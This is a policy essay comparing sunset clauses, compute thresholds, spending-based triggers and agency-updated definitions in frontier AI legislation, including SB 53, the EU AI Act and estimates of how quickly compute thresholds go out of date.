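Exact duties can also fail. Amodei writes that when his company bound itself to fixed lists of safety requirements, requirements that turned out to matter very little could take up 95 percent of the compliance effort, while some of the biggest risks weren't on the list. A company can change its own policy once it notices this, but legislation is much harder to change. The enforcement argument therefore supports a precise definition of who is covered more strongly than it supports a detailed statutory list of safety measures.

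It is less clear whether precision protects a law in court. *Compromise Necessary but Not Sufficient for AI Preemption* (Jung, 2026) describes what happened to Colorado's AI Act, a broad law on high-risk systems. X.AI sued to block it in April 2026. Two weeks later, the US Justice Department joined the case against the state, and Colorado's attorney general agreed the same day to pause enforcement. Three days after that, a court blocked enforcement fully. Colorado then replaced the Act with a narrower one.

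The attorney general backed down before the court acted, so the case shows little about how judges treat broad wording, though someone who favors narrow rules could take it as a warning. A narrow law could also face constitutional objections unrelated to its scope, such as a claim that it forces companies to speak.

Bullock offers better evidence on a related point. Courts have become skeptical of agencies that read large powers into general grants of authority, so he thinks legislators who want an agency to be able to act when an audit finds poor safeguards should write that power into the statute. He would still give the agency broad authority to make rules about audits, and he does not ask for a definition tied to today's models or for safety duties that expire.

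### Passing a law sooner

Supporters of narrow rules can point out that a modest bill attracts less opposition. CSIS found that the most demanding state bills on frontier AI failed, while those that matched what companies already did became law.

Narrow scope doesn't explain that pattern very well. SB 1047, the vetoed California bill, started from the same compute threshold as SB 53 and added a cost floor, so it covered no broader a range of models. The heavier duties it would have imposed seem a likelier reason for its failure. This is a problem for the safety argument for narrow rules, because a bill strict enough to justify its narrow scope may not pass as quickly as a narrow bill is supposed to.

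An end date might win a bill the votes it lacks. Ohm imagines a surveillance bill that is just short of a majority and faces fierce opposition. If its sponsors offer to let it expire after four years, undecided legislators know they will get a second vote, and opponents have less reason to keep fighting it. He thinks narrow wording could have a similar effect if legislators recognize that it will go out of date.

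Congress did something like this in 2007, when it widened the government's power to monitor foreign communications. It worried that it was acting in a rush, so it made the law expire after six months. In 2008, after the law had expired, Congress passed a successor with different wording but, by Ohm's account, the same goals. The expiration date may have made it easier to act quickly, but reconsidering the law did not lead to a very different policy.

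Leicht thinks small requests can weaken political support. A politician who is told that AI is the most dangerous technology ever built, and is then asked only for a reporting requirement, may doubt the warning or decide the issue isn't worth taking up. He concedes that some supporters will back only minimal measures, but thinks that to champion the cause, a politician needs a solution in proportion to the problem.

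Speed matters to people who expect danger soon. In 2024 Anthropic urged governments to act within eighteen months, preferably through federal law. It also feared that burdensome or illogical rules would discredit the effort to prevent catastrophes. California and New York acted within that time, but Congress did not.

### Keeping a weak first law from becoming a ceiling

The argument for an end date is most persuasive where a first law would be hard to improve. Americans for Responsible Innovation accepts SB 53 as a good first step for California, whose legislature passes hundreds of bills a year and could amend it. Congress can take years to change a law even when most people agree it should. If Congress copied SB 53, the group warns, it could "lock in a standard that cannot keep up with an evolving technology".

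A weak federal law becomes a ceiling if it also stops states from going further. An opponent quoted in the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* said that the Great American AI Act, a draft federal bill, "replaces a state floor with a federal ceiling". The draft would override state laws for only three years, but Bullock still fears that passing it could lock in an inadequate 2026 framework indefinitely. He prefers its safety provisions to those in any other federal proposal, but expects states to need stronger laws in 2027, 2028 and 2029.

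Anthropic's history shows how quickly a company's position on safety can move beyond what a first law requires. In 2024 it wanted regulation to be "as surgical as possible". It proposed that companies publish the results of their risk evaluations and safety plans like its own Responsible Scaling Policy, which requires stronger safeguards as models reach stated levels of capability. Regulators would have some way to check these statements and reward good plans, and the rules would be simple and flexible. Amodei later explained this caution by saying that in 2023 and 2024 nobody knew what form the risks would take or how best to test for them, so a detailed law might have created pointless work and missed the real dangers. Like Reason Foundation, he expected published information to help legislators write a better law in time. Anthropic has since supported the laws in California, New York and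 Illinois.

By June 2026 Anthropic wanted much more regulation. *Policy on the AI Exponential*, a summary of its new proposals, states that transparency alone is "no longer sufficient". The main evidence was that Anthropic's model Claude Mythos Preview had found thousands of serious software vulnerabilities, including some in every major operating system and browser. Amodei called for mandatory outside testing in four areas: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control over AI systems, and automated research that could make the other three worse. He compared the system he wanted to aircraft regulation, and thought still tougher measures might be needed fairly soon.

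SB 53 had then been in force for about five months, and Illinois had not yet enacted SB 315. Anthropic sells the models that all these rules cover, so its change of position is not neutral evidence of the danger. But it had favored starting with transparency partly because it expected better evidence to justify stricter rules, and it judged that this evidence had arrived within months of the first law.

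Neither the 2024 essay nor the 2026 framework proposes an end date. Anthropic would have an agency review the criteria for which companies are covered at least once a year, and suggests adding a capability threshold if dangerous models become cheaper to train. Americans for Responsible Innovation also prefers an agency to an expiry date. It wants officials to be able to change which models and developers a federal law covers, what their safety plans must contain and which incidents they must report.

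An end date probably would not have helped much in this case. With an eighteen-month sunset from its signing in September 2025, SB 53 would have expired in March 2027, nine months after Anthropic decided the law's approach was too weak. A three-year term would have run until September 2028. California could strengthen the permanent law at any time before either date. A sunset sets the latest time for a debate that may be needed much earlier.

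The shift in the burden of proof that Dickinson and Frazier welcome would also work against safety advocates, who would have to bargain to keep existing duties before they could ask for stricter ones. They would be in a stronger position if the companies also stood to lose something, such as protection from state laws. Safety advocates therefore have good reason to put the end date on that protection and leave the duties in force. In an earlier post for LawAI, Bullock proposed that Congress displace state AI laws in narrow categories, step by step over a period of years. That would bring legislators back to the issue repeatedly without ending any safety rule.

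### A lapse when the danger is greatest

The main objection from within the safety camp is that a law could expire just as the risk peaks. Amodei thinks that if computing power keeps improving AI as it has for a decade, it will probably produce what he calls "a country of geniuses in a datacenter" within another year or two. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, has published a scenario in which superintelligence would have arrived in 2030 if the American and Chinese governments had not acted to delay it. The group presents the scenario as a recommendation, not a prediction. But on that timeline, a three-year law enacted in December 2026 would expire in December 2029, just before superintelligence could arrive.

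Legislators might see little reason to hurry if a safety law came up for renewal before the danger was obvious. Leicht says the danger may not build up gradually. Models could stay just short of a critical ability for months until a fairly small improvement took them past it, and the renewal vote could fall in those months. Supporters of expiry could reply that legislators are unlikely to let a safety law lapse when the danger is obvious, and Amodei did find policymakers unusually open to action in 2026, after the evidence from Mythos. But he also warns that AI could go from a toy to a "country of geniuses" in the several years Congress can take to act.

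A lapse would also be hard to reverse quickly. Bullock argues that a government cannot build the expertise to regulate advanced AI in days or even months. Staff whose legal mandate had ended might leave before a new one was passed. For people who expect the most dangerous period to begin within a few years, this is a strong reason to keep the law in force and let an agency revise it.

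## The case for durable rules that an agency keeps up to date

People who want durable rules agree that lawmakers can't foresee how developers will be building AI in five years. They conclude that a permanent statute should set out what won't change, such as its purpose, and leave out or delegate the rest. They disagree about how to do this. Some free-market writers would leave AI out of the law altogether and punish harm however it comes about. Dean Ball and Ketan Ramakrishnan would regulate the companies that spend the most on developing AI. Researchers at the Institute for Law & AI, among others, would keep a definition based on models and have an agency revise it.

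### Law that ignores the technology

*As Congress Releases the AI Regulatory Hounds, A Reminder* (2025), an essay from the free-market think tank AEI, argues for technology-neutral law because technologies and their marketing names change quickly while human interests don't. Killing someone with a hammer or a car was illegal long before anyone worried about AI, and the law against killing doesn't need to be amended when a new machine makes killing possible.

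The essay also argues that nobody can define AI well enough to regulate it. Colorado's 2024 law, since replaced, covered any machine-based system that infers from its inputs how to generate outputs that can influence "physical or virtual environments". AEI doubts that this wording excludes a light switch. It wants Colorado to ban wrongful discrimination regardless of how it is carried out, and it opposes both state and federal rules specific to AI.

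The complaint about definitions has less force against frontier laws, since a threshold of 10^26 training operations excludes devices as simple as a light switch. The essay criticizes New York's bill along with Colorado's, although New York's already used a compute threshold. But harm-based law has an advantage over any definition of a frontier model, because it covers a new kind of AI as soon as someone invents it and so never has a scope gap.

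Its weakness is that courts and prosecutors usually act after someone has been hurt. The frontier laws concern catastrophes, and a company responsible for one might not be able to pay for the damage. A ban on killing also doesn't require a developer to test a model or report a near miss. AEI can accept this because it considers the chance that AI will kill people "tiny but grossly hyped", and expects that delaying AI would cost more lives than regulation would save. Anyone who thinks the danger is greater needs some duties that apply before the harm, and a law imposing them has to specify who must comply.

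### Regulating developers instead of models

Ball, a policy writer who later joined the White House science and technology office, and Ramakrishnan, a law professor, would decide whom the rules cover by looking at the company rather than its models. In *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (2025), a paper for the Carnegie Endowment, they suggest covering any developer that spent more than $1 billion on research and development of advanced general-purpose AI in the previous calendar year, or that plans to spend that much in the current one. The figure is an illustration, and lawmakers could instead count only spending on computing or combine several tests.

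American law already regulates banks and insurers largely this way. Financial products change quickly, and a failure in a bank's processes can suddenly make a safe product risky. Regulators approve drugs one at a time because a drug takes years to develop, and its maker's actions rarely make it more dangerous after it goes on sale. Ball and Ramakrishnan think frontier AI is much more like banking than like drugs.

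They use OpenAI's o1 to show how a compute threshold can fail. OpenAI trained this model, released in September 2024, to reason before answering, and it does better when it uses more computing power on a question. A much smaller version, o1-mini, could outperform many frontier models at mathematics and coding, yet California's vetoed SB 1047 almost certainly would not have covered it.

Training compute is also becoming harder to count. A developer may use one model to generate training data for another, and lawmakers have to decide whether that computation counts toward the second model's total, and whether failed training runs count too. If a model keeps learning after release, all the computing its users consume might count as training. California's SB 53 counts later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, but states could answer the remaining questions differently, and companies would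 have an incentive to choose the accounting that keeps them below the threshold.

A spending trigger avoids these questions. Suppose a new company spends $3 billion a year on AI research and, instead of ever training a very large model, trains 200 smaller ones that work together, each with 2 × 10^25 operations. If California counted each model separately, none would be a frontier model and SB 53's duties would not apply. The spending trigger would cover the company from its first year because it counts planned as well as past spending.

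The trigger should still work if developers abandon today's methods, because the leading companies will probably still spend enormous sums on whatever replaces them. Ball and Ramakrishnan expect the figure to need changing much less often than a model-based threshold, though they don't claim it could stay fixed forever. It is also easier for legislators without technical training to follow which companies spend the most than how those companies train their models.

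Regulating the company also covers dangers that don't come from any one model. A developer might guard an important algorithm so badly that a foreign government steals it, or fail to notice an employee sabotaging its safety systems. Reporting becomes simpler too, because a covered company could report at regular intervals on any dangerous new abilities it had found, and regulators would not have to decide when an updated model counts as a new one.

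The sample wording is less neutral than the idea behind it, because it describes models trained on "extensive, diverse datasets" and mentions deep neural networks "or comparable machine learning architectures". A company whose system learned mainly from its own experience could argue that the law didn't cover it. A drafter could fix this by defining the research by its aim, but would then have to make sure the definition excluded ordinary software.

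Lawmakers also lose much of the benefit if they apply a spending test only to companies that meet a compute threshold, as Anthropic's 2026 framework does. If a new method needed far less training compute, companies using it could fall outside that framework no matter how much they spent.

A company might try to avoid the rules by splitting its research among several subsidiaries, each below the threshold. Ball and Ramakrishnan reply that courts and regulators have long dealt with similar tricks in bankruptcy, labor and banking law. Only a few companies can claim to be at the frontier, so an attempt by one of them would be easy to spot.

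A harder problem is that a dangerous developer may be small. In *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, which Governor Newsom requested, Bommasani, Singer and colleagues (2025) advised against generic thresholds based on company size. They pointed to DeepSeek, a Chinese company, as evidence that a small organization can build an influential and potentially risky model. A threshold based on staff numbers could miss such a company and catch a large manufacturer that was only trying out AI. The spending trigger would exempt the manufacturer, because it counts only money spent on developing advanced AI, but it could still miss a capable developer that spends little.

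Ball and Ramakrishnan concede that if dangerous abilities spread to models well behind the frontier, rules for the largest developers would still be necessary but might not be enough, and that they have no very good answer for the rest. A spending trigger therefore still works after a paradigm change if frontier AI stays expensive. If the new method made dangerous AI cheap, the trigger could fail at the same time as a compute threshold.

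### A lasting statute with a definition that can change

People who favor letting an agency update a rule assume that its first definition will go wrong. In *LawAI's comments on the Draft Report* (2025), Mackenzie Arnold and Sarah Bernardo of the Institute for Law & AI told California's working group that updating is "perhaps the most important element of an AI policy". At the time, they preferred compute thresholds to ones based on the developer, provided that lawmakers combined compute with other tests. But they expected any fixed threshold to become obsolete, by covering too many models or too few.

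They identify three reasons legislators hesitate to let an agency make the changes. Sudden revisions could disrupt companies' plans, the agency could extend the law to things legislators never meant to regulate, and it might not know enough to do the job well.

Their answer to overreach is a *purpose clause*, a passage in the statute that states what the law is for and requires later updates to serve that purpose. In one of their examples, an update could cover only models that are the most advanced to date in at least one field, or that substantially increase the risk of a named harm. That would let an agency cover a small model that gave unusual help with biological weapons, but not ordinary customer-service chatbots. The clause could also direct the agency to stop covering models it is confident pose little or no risk.

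Reviewing the rules on a fixed timetable would make changes more predictable. The statute would list the evidence the agency must consider and give companies notice and a chance to comment. Legislators would choose an agency with technical expertise and give it enough money, data and staff to carry out the reviews and to act on urgent problems between them.

Legislators also have to decide how much of the definition the agency may change. Bommasani and colleagues argue that it must be possible to replace the measurement as well as the threshold. American export controls on supercomputers show why. According to *Legal Considerations for Defining "Frontier Model"*, the rules in the 1990s defined a supercomputer by how many operations a second it could theoretically perform. Ordinary commercial computers soon passed the limit, so the Clinton administration had to raise it repeatedly. Eventually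 the measurement became obsolete, and for several years the controls were ineffective at best. An agency that could change only the 10^26 threshold would have the same problem if training compute stopped being a good guide to what a model can do.

Michelle Lopes Maldonado's proposal for the Center for Data Innovation, a think tank, would replace the threshold of 10^26 operations now. The threshold was meant for a handful of models, but Maldonado cites a projection by the research group Epoch AI that about 30 notable models will exceed it by 2027 and more than 200 by 2030. A distilled model with similar abilities can also stay below it. She wants Congress to direct the federal Center for AI Standards and Innovation to consult companies and write a definition based on the capabilities that could lead to catastrophe, and to create a process for updating it regularly. This would also help keep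 the states' definitions from diverging.

Under a capability test, whether the law applies depends on what a model can do, regardless of how its developer built it. But a developer can't measure a model's abilities until after training, so it can't know at the outset whether the law will apply. Ball and Ramakrishnan add that companies would have a reason not to look for dangerous abilities if those abilities triggered legal duties.

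A two-stage test reduces both problems. Compute or spending would decide which companies have to test their models, and the results would decide which further duties apply. A company above the first threshold would know early that it had to test, and couldn't avoid the law by not testing. Arnold and Bernardo recommend using compute as the initial filter and adding capability evaluations. Bommasani and colleagues also think compute works best as an inexpensive first screen. A model that needed little compute could still fall below the first threshold, so the agency would need the power to change that stage too.

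### How Europe has used its power to update

The EU's AI Act is the closest thing to a working example. Under Article 51(3), the European Commission "shall" amend the thresholds when necessary to reflect the state of the art, for example when algorithms or hardware become more efficient. The law firm Pinsent Masons calls this a statutory duty. In its question-and-answer document *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024), the Commission explains that it could change the existing thresholds or add new ones.

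By late July 2026 the threshold was still 10^25. In April, Bertuzzi (2026) reported in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* that the threshold dated from 2023 and that observers expected tens of models to pass it within months. Experts and EU governments had urged the Commission to update it, but the Commission had not committed to doing so. However, LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026) describes an internal note that listed a review of the threshold among the Commission's priorities for the year and ranked work on the criteria for systemic risk lower.

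Meanwhile, the European Parliament and the Council amended the AI Act itself. On 8 July they adopted *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which simplifies how the Act takes effect. No sunset clause forced them to act, and they finished before the Commission had changed the threshold. This is evidence against the idea that legislators leave permanent laws alone, but also against the idea that an agency with the power to update rules will always act faster than a legislature.

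The delay matters less in the EU than it would in California, because the EU's threshold doesn't conclusively determine which models the law covers. But a threshold that catches too many models still takes up officials' time. Stan (2026), in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*, reported that the unit responsible for evaluating models had 36 staff just before the Commission gained the power in August to demand access to models.

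Thibault Schrepel, a law professor in Amsterdam, thinks the EU's digital laws are poorly designed for change. In *The Future-Proof Fantasy of AI Regulation* (2025), he assessed eight of them, adopted between 2022 and 2024, against fourteen criteria for how well a law can adapt. His findings on monitoring, triggers and reviews were mostly unfavorable:

| Feature | What Schrepel found in the eight laws |
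|---|---|
| Monitoring | About 75% require some data on the law's effects; one requires real-time monitoring, and only for very large platforms |
| Machine-readable reports | Two laws require them |
| Triggers for change | Six use phrases such as "where appropriate", which leave the decision open |
| Who can start a change | Only the Commission, in all eight |
| Review cycle | Typically three or five years |

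The study measures what the laws provide for, which may differ from what officials do. A law with weak review provisions could still change often if officials paid attention. The Commission has a monopoly on starting changes partly because the EU's treaties give it the sole right to propose most legislation.

Schrepel understates what the AI Act requires of the Commission. He writes that Article 112(10) allows the Commission to propose amendments but doesn't say that it "shall". In the European Commission's published text, the Commission "shall, if necessary" propose them. His practical point mostly holds, because the Commission decides what is necessary. Article 51(3) also combines "shall" with "when necessary", and the Commission had not set a new threshold under it two years after the Act came into force.

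Article 112 doesn't require the Commission to review the threshold soon either. Its annual reviews cover prohibited practices and the list of high-risk uses, so the first scheduled review certain to cover the threshold is the report on the whole Act due in August 2029. The article does require the Commission to evaluate by August 2028 whether the AI Office, which supervises these models, has enough powers and resources. That is a useful check on whether the agency can keep the rules up to date, but it comes four years after the Act took effect.

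Schrepel still wants EU law to adapt. He would keep basic principles in the main statute and put technical details, such as compute limits, in rules that officials can change faster. National authorities, technical bodies and civil society groups could start a review once a measurable limit was passed. For example, the AI Act could require a decision within 90 days once 30 models exceeded its compute threshold. He also thinks some specific rules must be allowed to end, so an expiry date on a technical rule could fit his scheme, though the main statute would last.

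### What American courts allow agencies to do

A federal agency in the United States would face more legal obstacles than the Commission. Until 2024, a doctrine called *Chevron* deference required courts to accept an agency's reasonable interpretation of an ambiguous statute. The Supreme Court ended that doctrine in *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo*. Judges now decide for themselves what a statute means, and the agency's view counts only as far as it persuades them.

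*Legal Considerations* illustrates the difference with electric motors. Congress had authorized the Department of Energy to set efficiency standards for small electric motors but had not precisely defined them. In 2010 the department decided that motors of up to three horsepower counted as small. Manufacturers sued, arguing that a motor above one horsepower was not small. In 2011 a court found the statute ambiguous and upheld the department's definition. Today a court would choose whichever definition fitted the statute better, unless it found that Congress had meant the department to decide.

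Suppose a federal law covered any model as capable as one trained with 10^26 operations in 2024, but did not authorize an agency to translate that standard into a new compute figure each year. A developer could challenge every figure the agency published. Congress can avoid this by expressly giving the agency power to define the term. *Legal Considerations* argues that the ruling still allows such express grants of power, so Justice Elena Kagan somewhat overstated its effect when she warned in her dissent that courts would now play a commanding role in deciding which rules constrain AI.

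Even an express power can be too narrow. If Congress allowed an agency to update a compute threshold, a court might not let the agency switch to a different measurement when training compute stopped mattering. A very broad power can also be challenged. Under the *major questions doctrine*, which the Supreme Court first named in 2022, an agency needs clear authorization from Congress to decide a matter of great economic or political significance. *Legal Considerations* gives the example of an agency that uses a compute threshold for ten years and then adds a capability test to cover a new type of AI that needs little compute. A skeptical court could rule that Congress had never clearly authorized such a large change.

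The legal risk is therefore greatest during a paradigm change, when the agency most needs to act. Congress could reduce this risk by stating the law's purpose and expressly allowing the agency to replace compute with capability, spending or another measurement. The purpose clause would limit the agency, but it would also help the agency in court as evidence of what Congress wanted. The spending trigger carries less of this risk because Congress can put it in the statute and rarely has to change it.

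Updating can also be slow. Federal agencies normally have to publish a proposed rule, invite comments and respond to them, which takes several months to several years. White House review of economically significant rules usually adds several more months. An update that took three years would be no faster than legislation under a three-year sunset. But Congress can set a deadline or shorten the procedure, and agencies can sometimes skip steps for good cause. In October 2023 the Commerce Department waived the usual 30-day wait before a rule restricting sales of advanced AI chips to China took effect.

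These doctrines concern federal agencies. California or Illinois could let a state agency update the state's definition, but that state's law would determine how much discretion the agency had.

### Changing the law without a vote

Even where courts allow it, letting an agency update a law means officials can change whom it covers without a vote by elected legislators. They could extend a catastrophe law to small companies, or raise the threshold until the law covered almost nobody. A government would have to defend repealing a safety law in public, whereas raising the threshold through a technical amendment might attract little attention outside the industry.

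The EU lets elected politicians veto such changes without having to write them. Under *Chapter XI* of the AI Act, the Commission must consult experts chosen by the member states before it changes the threshold. The change takes effect only if neither the Parliament nor the Council objects within three months, a period that either can extend by another three. Either can also revoke the Commission's power at any time.

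Congress could not copy this arrangement exactly. In *INS v. Chadha* (1983), the Supreme Court held that one chamber cannot cancel an executive decision on its own, so to cancel one, Congress would have to pass a measure that the president could veto. An American law would therefore have to rely more on a purpose clause, public comment and lawsuits.

A veto also can't force an agency to act. Congress could let the agency widen a definition but never narrow it, which might prevent weakening but would not suit a problem like the EU's, where the complaint is that the threshold catches too many models. It would be better to require the agency to decide by a set date whether the definition still serves the law's purpose, and to publish its reasons. If the agency missed the date, companies or safety groups could ask a court to order a decision, and the existing duties would stay in force until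 the agency decided.

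## Whether precise or broad AI definitions go out of date faster

The sooner a definition stops identifying the right systems, the more often it has to be rewritten. Dickinson treats quick aging as the tradeoff for precise wording, while supporters of durable rules expect broad wording to last longer. Lawmakers have now tried both precise and broad definitions of AI, and the results don't fully fit either view.

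### How 10^26 became the American threshold

President Biden introduced the figure of 10^26 operations as a stopgap in Executive Order 14110 of October 2023. Caputo (2025) explains in *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* that the order left the Secretary of Commerce to define a replacement. President Trump revoked the order on his first day back in office, in January 2025, but California put the same figure into SB 53 that September, and New York and Illinois use it too.

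The 10^26 threshold had no special technical significance in 2023, and Maldonado points out that no model on the market had reached it. The first model known to reach it was xAI's Grok 3 in February 2025, according to Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025). The threshold therefore covered no publicly known model for its first sixteen months.

A company can tell exactly whether its own model has crossed the threshold, but outsiders can only estimate how many models have crossed it since. Epoch AI's mid-2025 list gives figures above 10^26 for just two, Grok 3 at 4.6 × 10^26 and, more speculatively, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 at 1.5 × 10^26. Several others, such as OpenAI's o3 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, have no figure because their developers published too little. Where Epoch AI has to work backwards from a model's benchmark scores, its estimates are off by a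 factor of 2.2 on average.

Maldonado cites a projection of about 30 notable models above the threshold by the start of 2027 and more than 200 by 2030. It dates from May 2025 but is still Epoch AI's newest. If investment stalled, there would be about 10 models by 2027 and 61 by 2030. If investment surged and spread across many companies, there would be 80 by 2027 and 528 by 2030. The middle case assumes the compute used in the largest training run keeps growing 4.6-fold each year, which would require a $200 billion computing cluster by 2030. The projection counts each large training run once, however many versions of the model a company releases.

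Growth since then looks slower than the middle case. In September 2026, Epoch AI still listed xAI's Grok 4, released in July 2025, as the largest known training run, at about 5 × 10^26 operations. At 4.6-fold growth a year, some developer should have passed 2 × 10^27 by then, and one may have done so without announcing it.

More direct evidence came on 4 December 2026, when Anthropic's chief science officer published data on how the company's models had improved (Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*). As quoted by backslashN (2026) in *backslashN's Shortform*, a post on the forum LessWrong, the page also states that Anthropic's frontier models mostly used no more than 10^26 operations, including reinforcement learning, and that "in many cases they used considerably less". A commenter, Vladimir Nesov, added that the statement concerns most of the Claude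 models released in 2026, "including ones that have pushed the frontier of capabilities". That wording leaves room for the largest ones, such as Mythos, to have used more.

If other developers train the same way, the number of models above 10^26 at the start of 2027 will probably be closer to 10 than to 30. Some legislators worried that this threshold would soon cover too many models, but so far it hasn't. However, it apparently misses some of the best models in the world, which legislators meant it to cover.

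This is less of a problem for California's law because many of its duties apply to companies, not individual models. A developer has those duties if even one of its models was trained with more than 10^26 operations. But a Claude model below that threshold would not need its own release report, and a company whose models all stayed below it would have no duties under the frontier definition.

### Too many models, or the wrong ones

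A fixed compute threshold can end up catching too many models if large training runs become ordinary. By 2030 a model trained with 10^26 operations might be far behind the leaders, yet its developer would still have to assess catastrophic risks that the model was too weak to pose. The EU's threshold, at 10^25 operations, is closer to this point. Epoch AI had identified 33 models above it by mid-2025, and *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, a forecast by the research group GovAI, puts the number at 103 to 306 by the end of 2028.

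A definition based on training compute misses capable models if developers learn to get the same ability from less compute, mainly through better data and methods. In *The least understood driver of AI progress*, a February 2026 essay for Epoch AI, Anson Ho compares GPT-3, from 2020, with gpt-oss-20b, a small model that OpenAI released in 2025. The two took about the same training compute, but the newer one does far better on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge.

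Distillation can reduce training compute even more. DistilBERT, an early example, kept 97 percent of the abilities of a language model called BERT and took 3 percent of the compute to train. Part of this reduction comes from leaving out the compute used to train BERT. But a frontier law that counts only the distilled model's training will record very little compute.

A developer can also shift computing from training to use, as OpenAI did with o1. *Beyond Training* (2026) illustrates this with an ability that would take 10^26 training operations in a model that answers in one pass, but only 10^24 in one that reasons longer and tries the problem many times. The paper compared existing compute thresholds and found that all of them count training compute and ignore the compute used for answering.

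This substitution has limits. *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025) argues that the substitution could break the whole training-threshold approach, but concedes that many of the techniques stop helping after a while. A GPT-4-level model given 100,000 times its usual computing power might be unable to use most of it. Ho's essay cites an estimate that early reasoning models needed roughly a tenth of the training compute for the same performance on science and mathematics tests. A tenfold reduction is enough to take a model from well above the threshold to well below it, though a hundredfold reduction looks optimistic as a general rule.

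These two errors need opposite fixes. Epoch AI concludes from its projection that regulators must either cope with a large number of models or raise the threshold over time. *The Closing Window* (2026), a paper on how governments could lose the ability to restrain advanced AI, argues that the threshold must come down as dangerous models become cheaper to train. Both conclusions follow from the same trends, but the two works have different aims. A legislature that wants to watch the few leading companies should raise the threshold as training runs grow, while one that wants to cover every model able to help with a biological weapon should lower it and accept that it will reach more and more developers.

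California's law defines catastrophic risk by deaths and damage, which points toward lowering its 10^26 threshold. But its findings and revenue test point toward keeping the group of covered developers small. An official asked to update the threshold would need to know which purpose comes first, and neither an expiry date nor letting an agency set the number settles that.

### Working out the drift

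For a law aimed at a fixed level of danger, the speed of aging is a matter of arithmetic. Suppose that when the law passes, a certain ability takes 10^26 training operations, and that the compute needed for it halves every H months. After t months the ability takes

10^26 × 2^(−t/H)

operations. Reason Foundation's figure for efficiency gains was a doubling every 16 months. Over a three-year term, 36 months, the exponent is −36/16, or −2.25, and the compute needed falls to about 2.1 × 10^25. Epoch AI's best-known estimate, from 2024, was a halving time of 8 months, which gives 4.4 × 10^24.

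More recent estimates mostly show a faster fall in the compute needed for a given ability. Ho reviewed them in the February essay and gave a best guess of a tenfold fall each year, with an 80 percent chance that the true figure is between twofold and fiftyfold. At the tenfold rate, the compute needed halves every 3.6 months.

| Yearly fall in compute needed | Halving time (H) | Compute needed after 18 months | Compute needed after 36 months |
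|---|---|---|---|
| 1.7-fold (Reason Foundation) | 16 months | 4.6 × 10^25 | 2.1 × 10^25 |
| 2-fold (Ho's low end) | 12 months | 3.5 × 10^25 | 1.25 × 10^25 |
| 2.8-fold (Epoch AI's 2024 estimate) | 8 months | 2.1 × 10^25 | 4.4 × 10^24 |
| 10-fold (Ho's best guess) | 3.6 months | 3.2 × 10^24 | 1.0 × 10^23 |
| 50-fold (Ho's high end) | 2.1 months | 2.8 × 10^23 | 8.0 × 10^20 |

If Ho's best guess is right, the compute threshold in a law California passed in September 2025 would be a thousand times too high by September 2028. A developer could then match a 2025 model trained with 10^26 operations using about a third of the compute that went into GPT-3. That is hard to believe, and there are good reasons to doubt the bottom half of the table.

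Ho himself calls the evidence "pretty shoddy". Companies rarely publish their training compute, so researchers often fit a trend to a handful of models. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), which Ho helped to write, warns how misleading this can be. GPT-5 came out about a month after Grok 4 and performed about as well on a fifth of the compute, probably because OpenAI was better than xAI at training models. Treating that gap as a month of progress would imply that efficiency improves 5^12-fold a year, or more than 200 million times. When a dataset mixes companies, differences in their skill can also push an estimate up or down in ways that are harder to spot.

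The two models also illustrate how sharp the threshold is. If Grok 4 took 5 × 10^26 operations and GPT-5 took a fifth of that, GPT-5 was almost exactly at the 10^26 threshold, and nobody outside OpenAI could have known whether American law would treat the two alike.

The formula may also be wrong to assume that efficiency simply improves over time. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) suggests that much of the measured gain came from building bigger models. The paper compares the transformer, the design behind today's language models, with the older design it replaced. According to Ho, the transformer was 6.3 times as efficient at 10^15 operations and 26 times as efficient at 3 × 10^16. If the advantage grows with size, part of what looks like yearly progress happened because companies kept spending more, and a developer who stays small will see less of it. This correction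 is uncertain too, because the researchers ran their experiments below 10^18 operations and extrapolated to 10^23.

Small experiments by Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, also suggest slower drift. They trained models on each year's public data and with each year's public methods from 2019 to 2025. At 10^19 operations, the newer data cut the compute needed 12-fold and the newer methods cut it 3.7-fold. Multiplied together, that is about 44-fold over six years, or a halving time of roughly 13 months. But they tested only pretraining, at a ten-millionth of the legal threshold, and used public methods, which are presumably worse than the ones companies keep private.

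Other researchers estimate faster progress than Ho. MIRI, a research institute that campaigns to halt advanced AI, gets halving times of 2 to 2.9 months in *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* by averaging the same data in different ways. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a survey for governments, uses a range of two- to sixfold a year. I would put little weight on any single figure in the table, but every row shows the requirement falling, and even the slowest rate cuts it by almost four-fifths in three years.

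Thierer's 18-month sunset clause looked too short to gather evidence about a law's effects. On Ho's best guess, it would also be too long to keep a compute threshold accurate, because the compute needed would have fallen about thirtyfold before the law expired. If the faster estimates are right, somebody will need to adjust a narrow rule based on training compute during its term, whether or not it expires at the end, and no legislature will rewrite a statute every four months. California's yearly recommendations come closer to the right pace, but only if legislators act on them.

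If the slower estimates are right, a three-year law holds up fairly well. Lawmakers could also write the expected drift into the statute, for example by halving the threshold each year. None of the writers discussed here proposes this, and a fixed schedule would be wrong as soon as the trend changed.

### Caputo's warning about pretraining

Efficiency gains gradually make a threshold less relevant, but a change in how developers build AI could make it irrelevant much faster. In early 2025, Caputo, a researcher at the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, thought such a change had probably begun.

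Pretraining is the first and usually the largest stage of training, when a model learns to predict the next word in an enormous body of text. For several years, companies improved their models mainly by giving this stage more computing power and data. The results were fairly predictable, and the chips were scarce enough for governments to track. Caputo argued that nearly every major frontier AI rule, in force or in draft, depended on this approach continuing. He included American export controls on chips and the thresholds in Biden's order and the EU's AI Act.

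He saw two signs that it might not continue. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind had reportedly been disappointed by their latest large training runs, and several well-known researchers thought the supply of good text was running out. If more pretraining stopped helping, he reasoned, the leaders would stall, chips would get cheaper, and many other companies would catch up. They would then compete through methods that a compute threshold doesn't measure, and regulators would have to watch dozens of companies instead of five or six.

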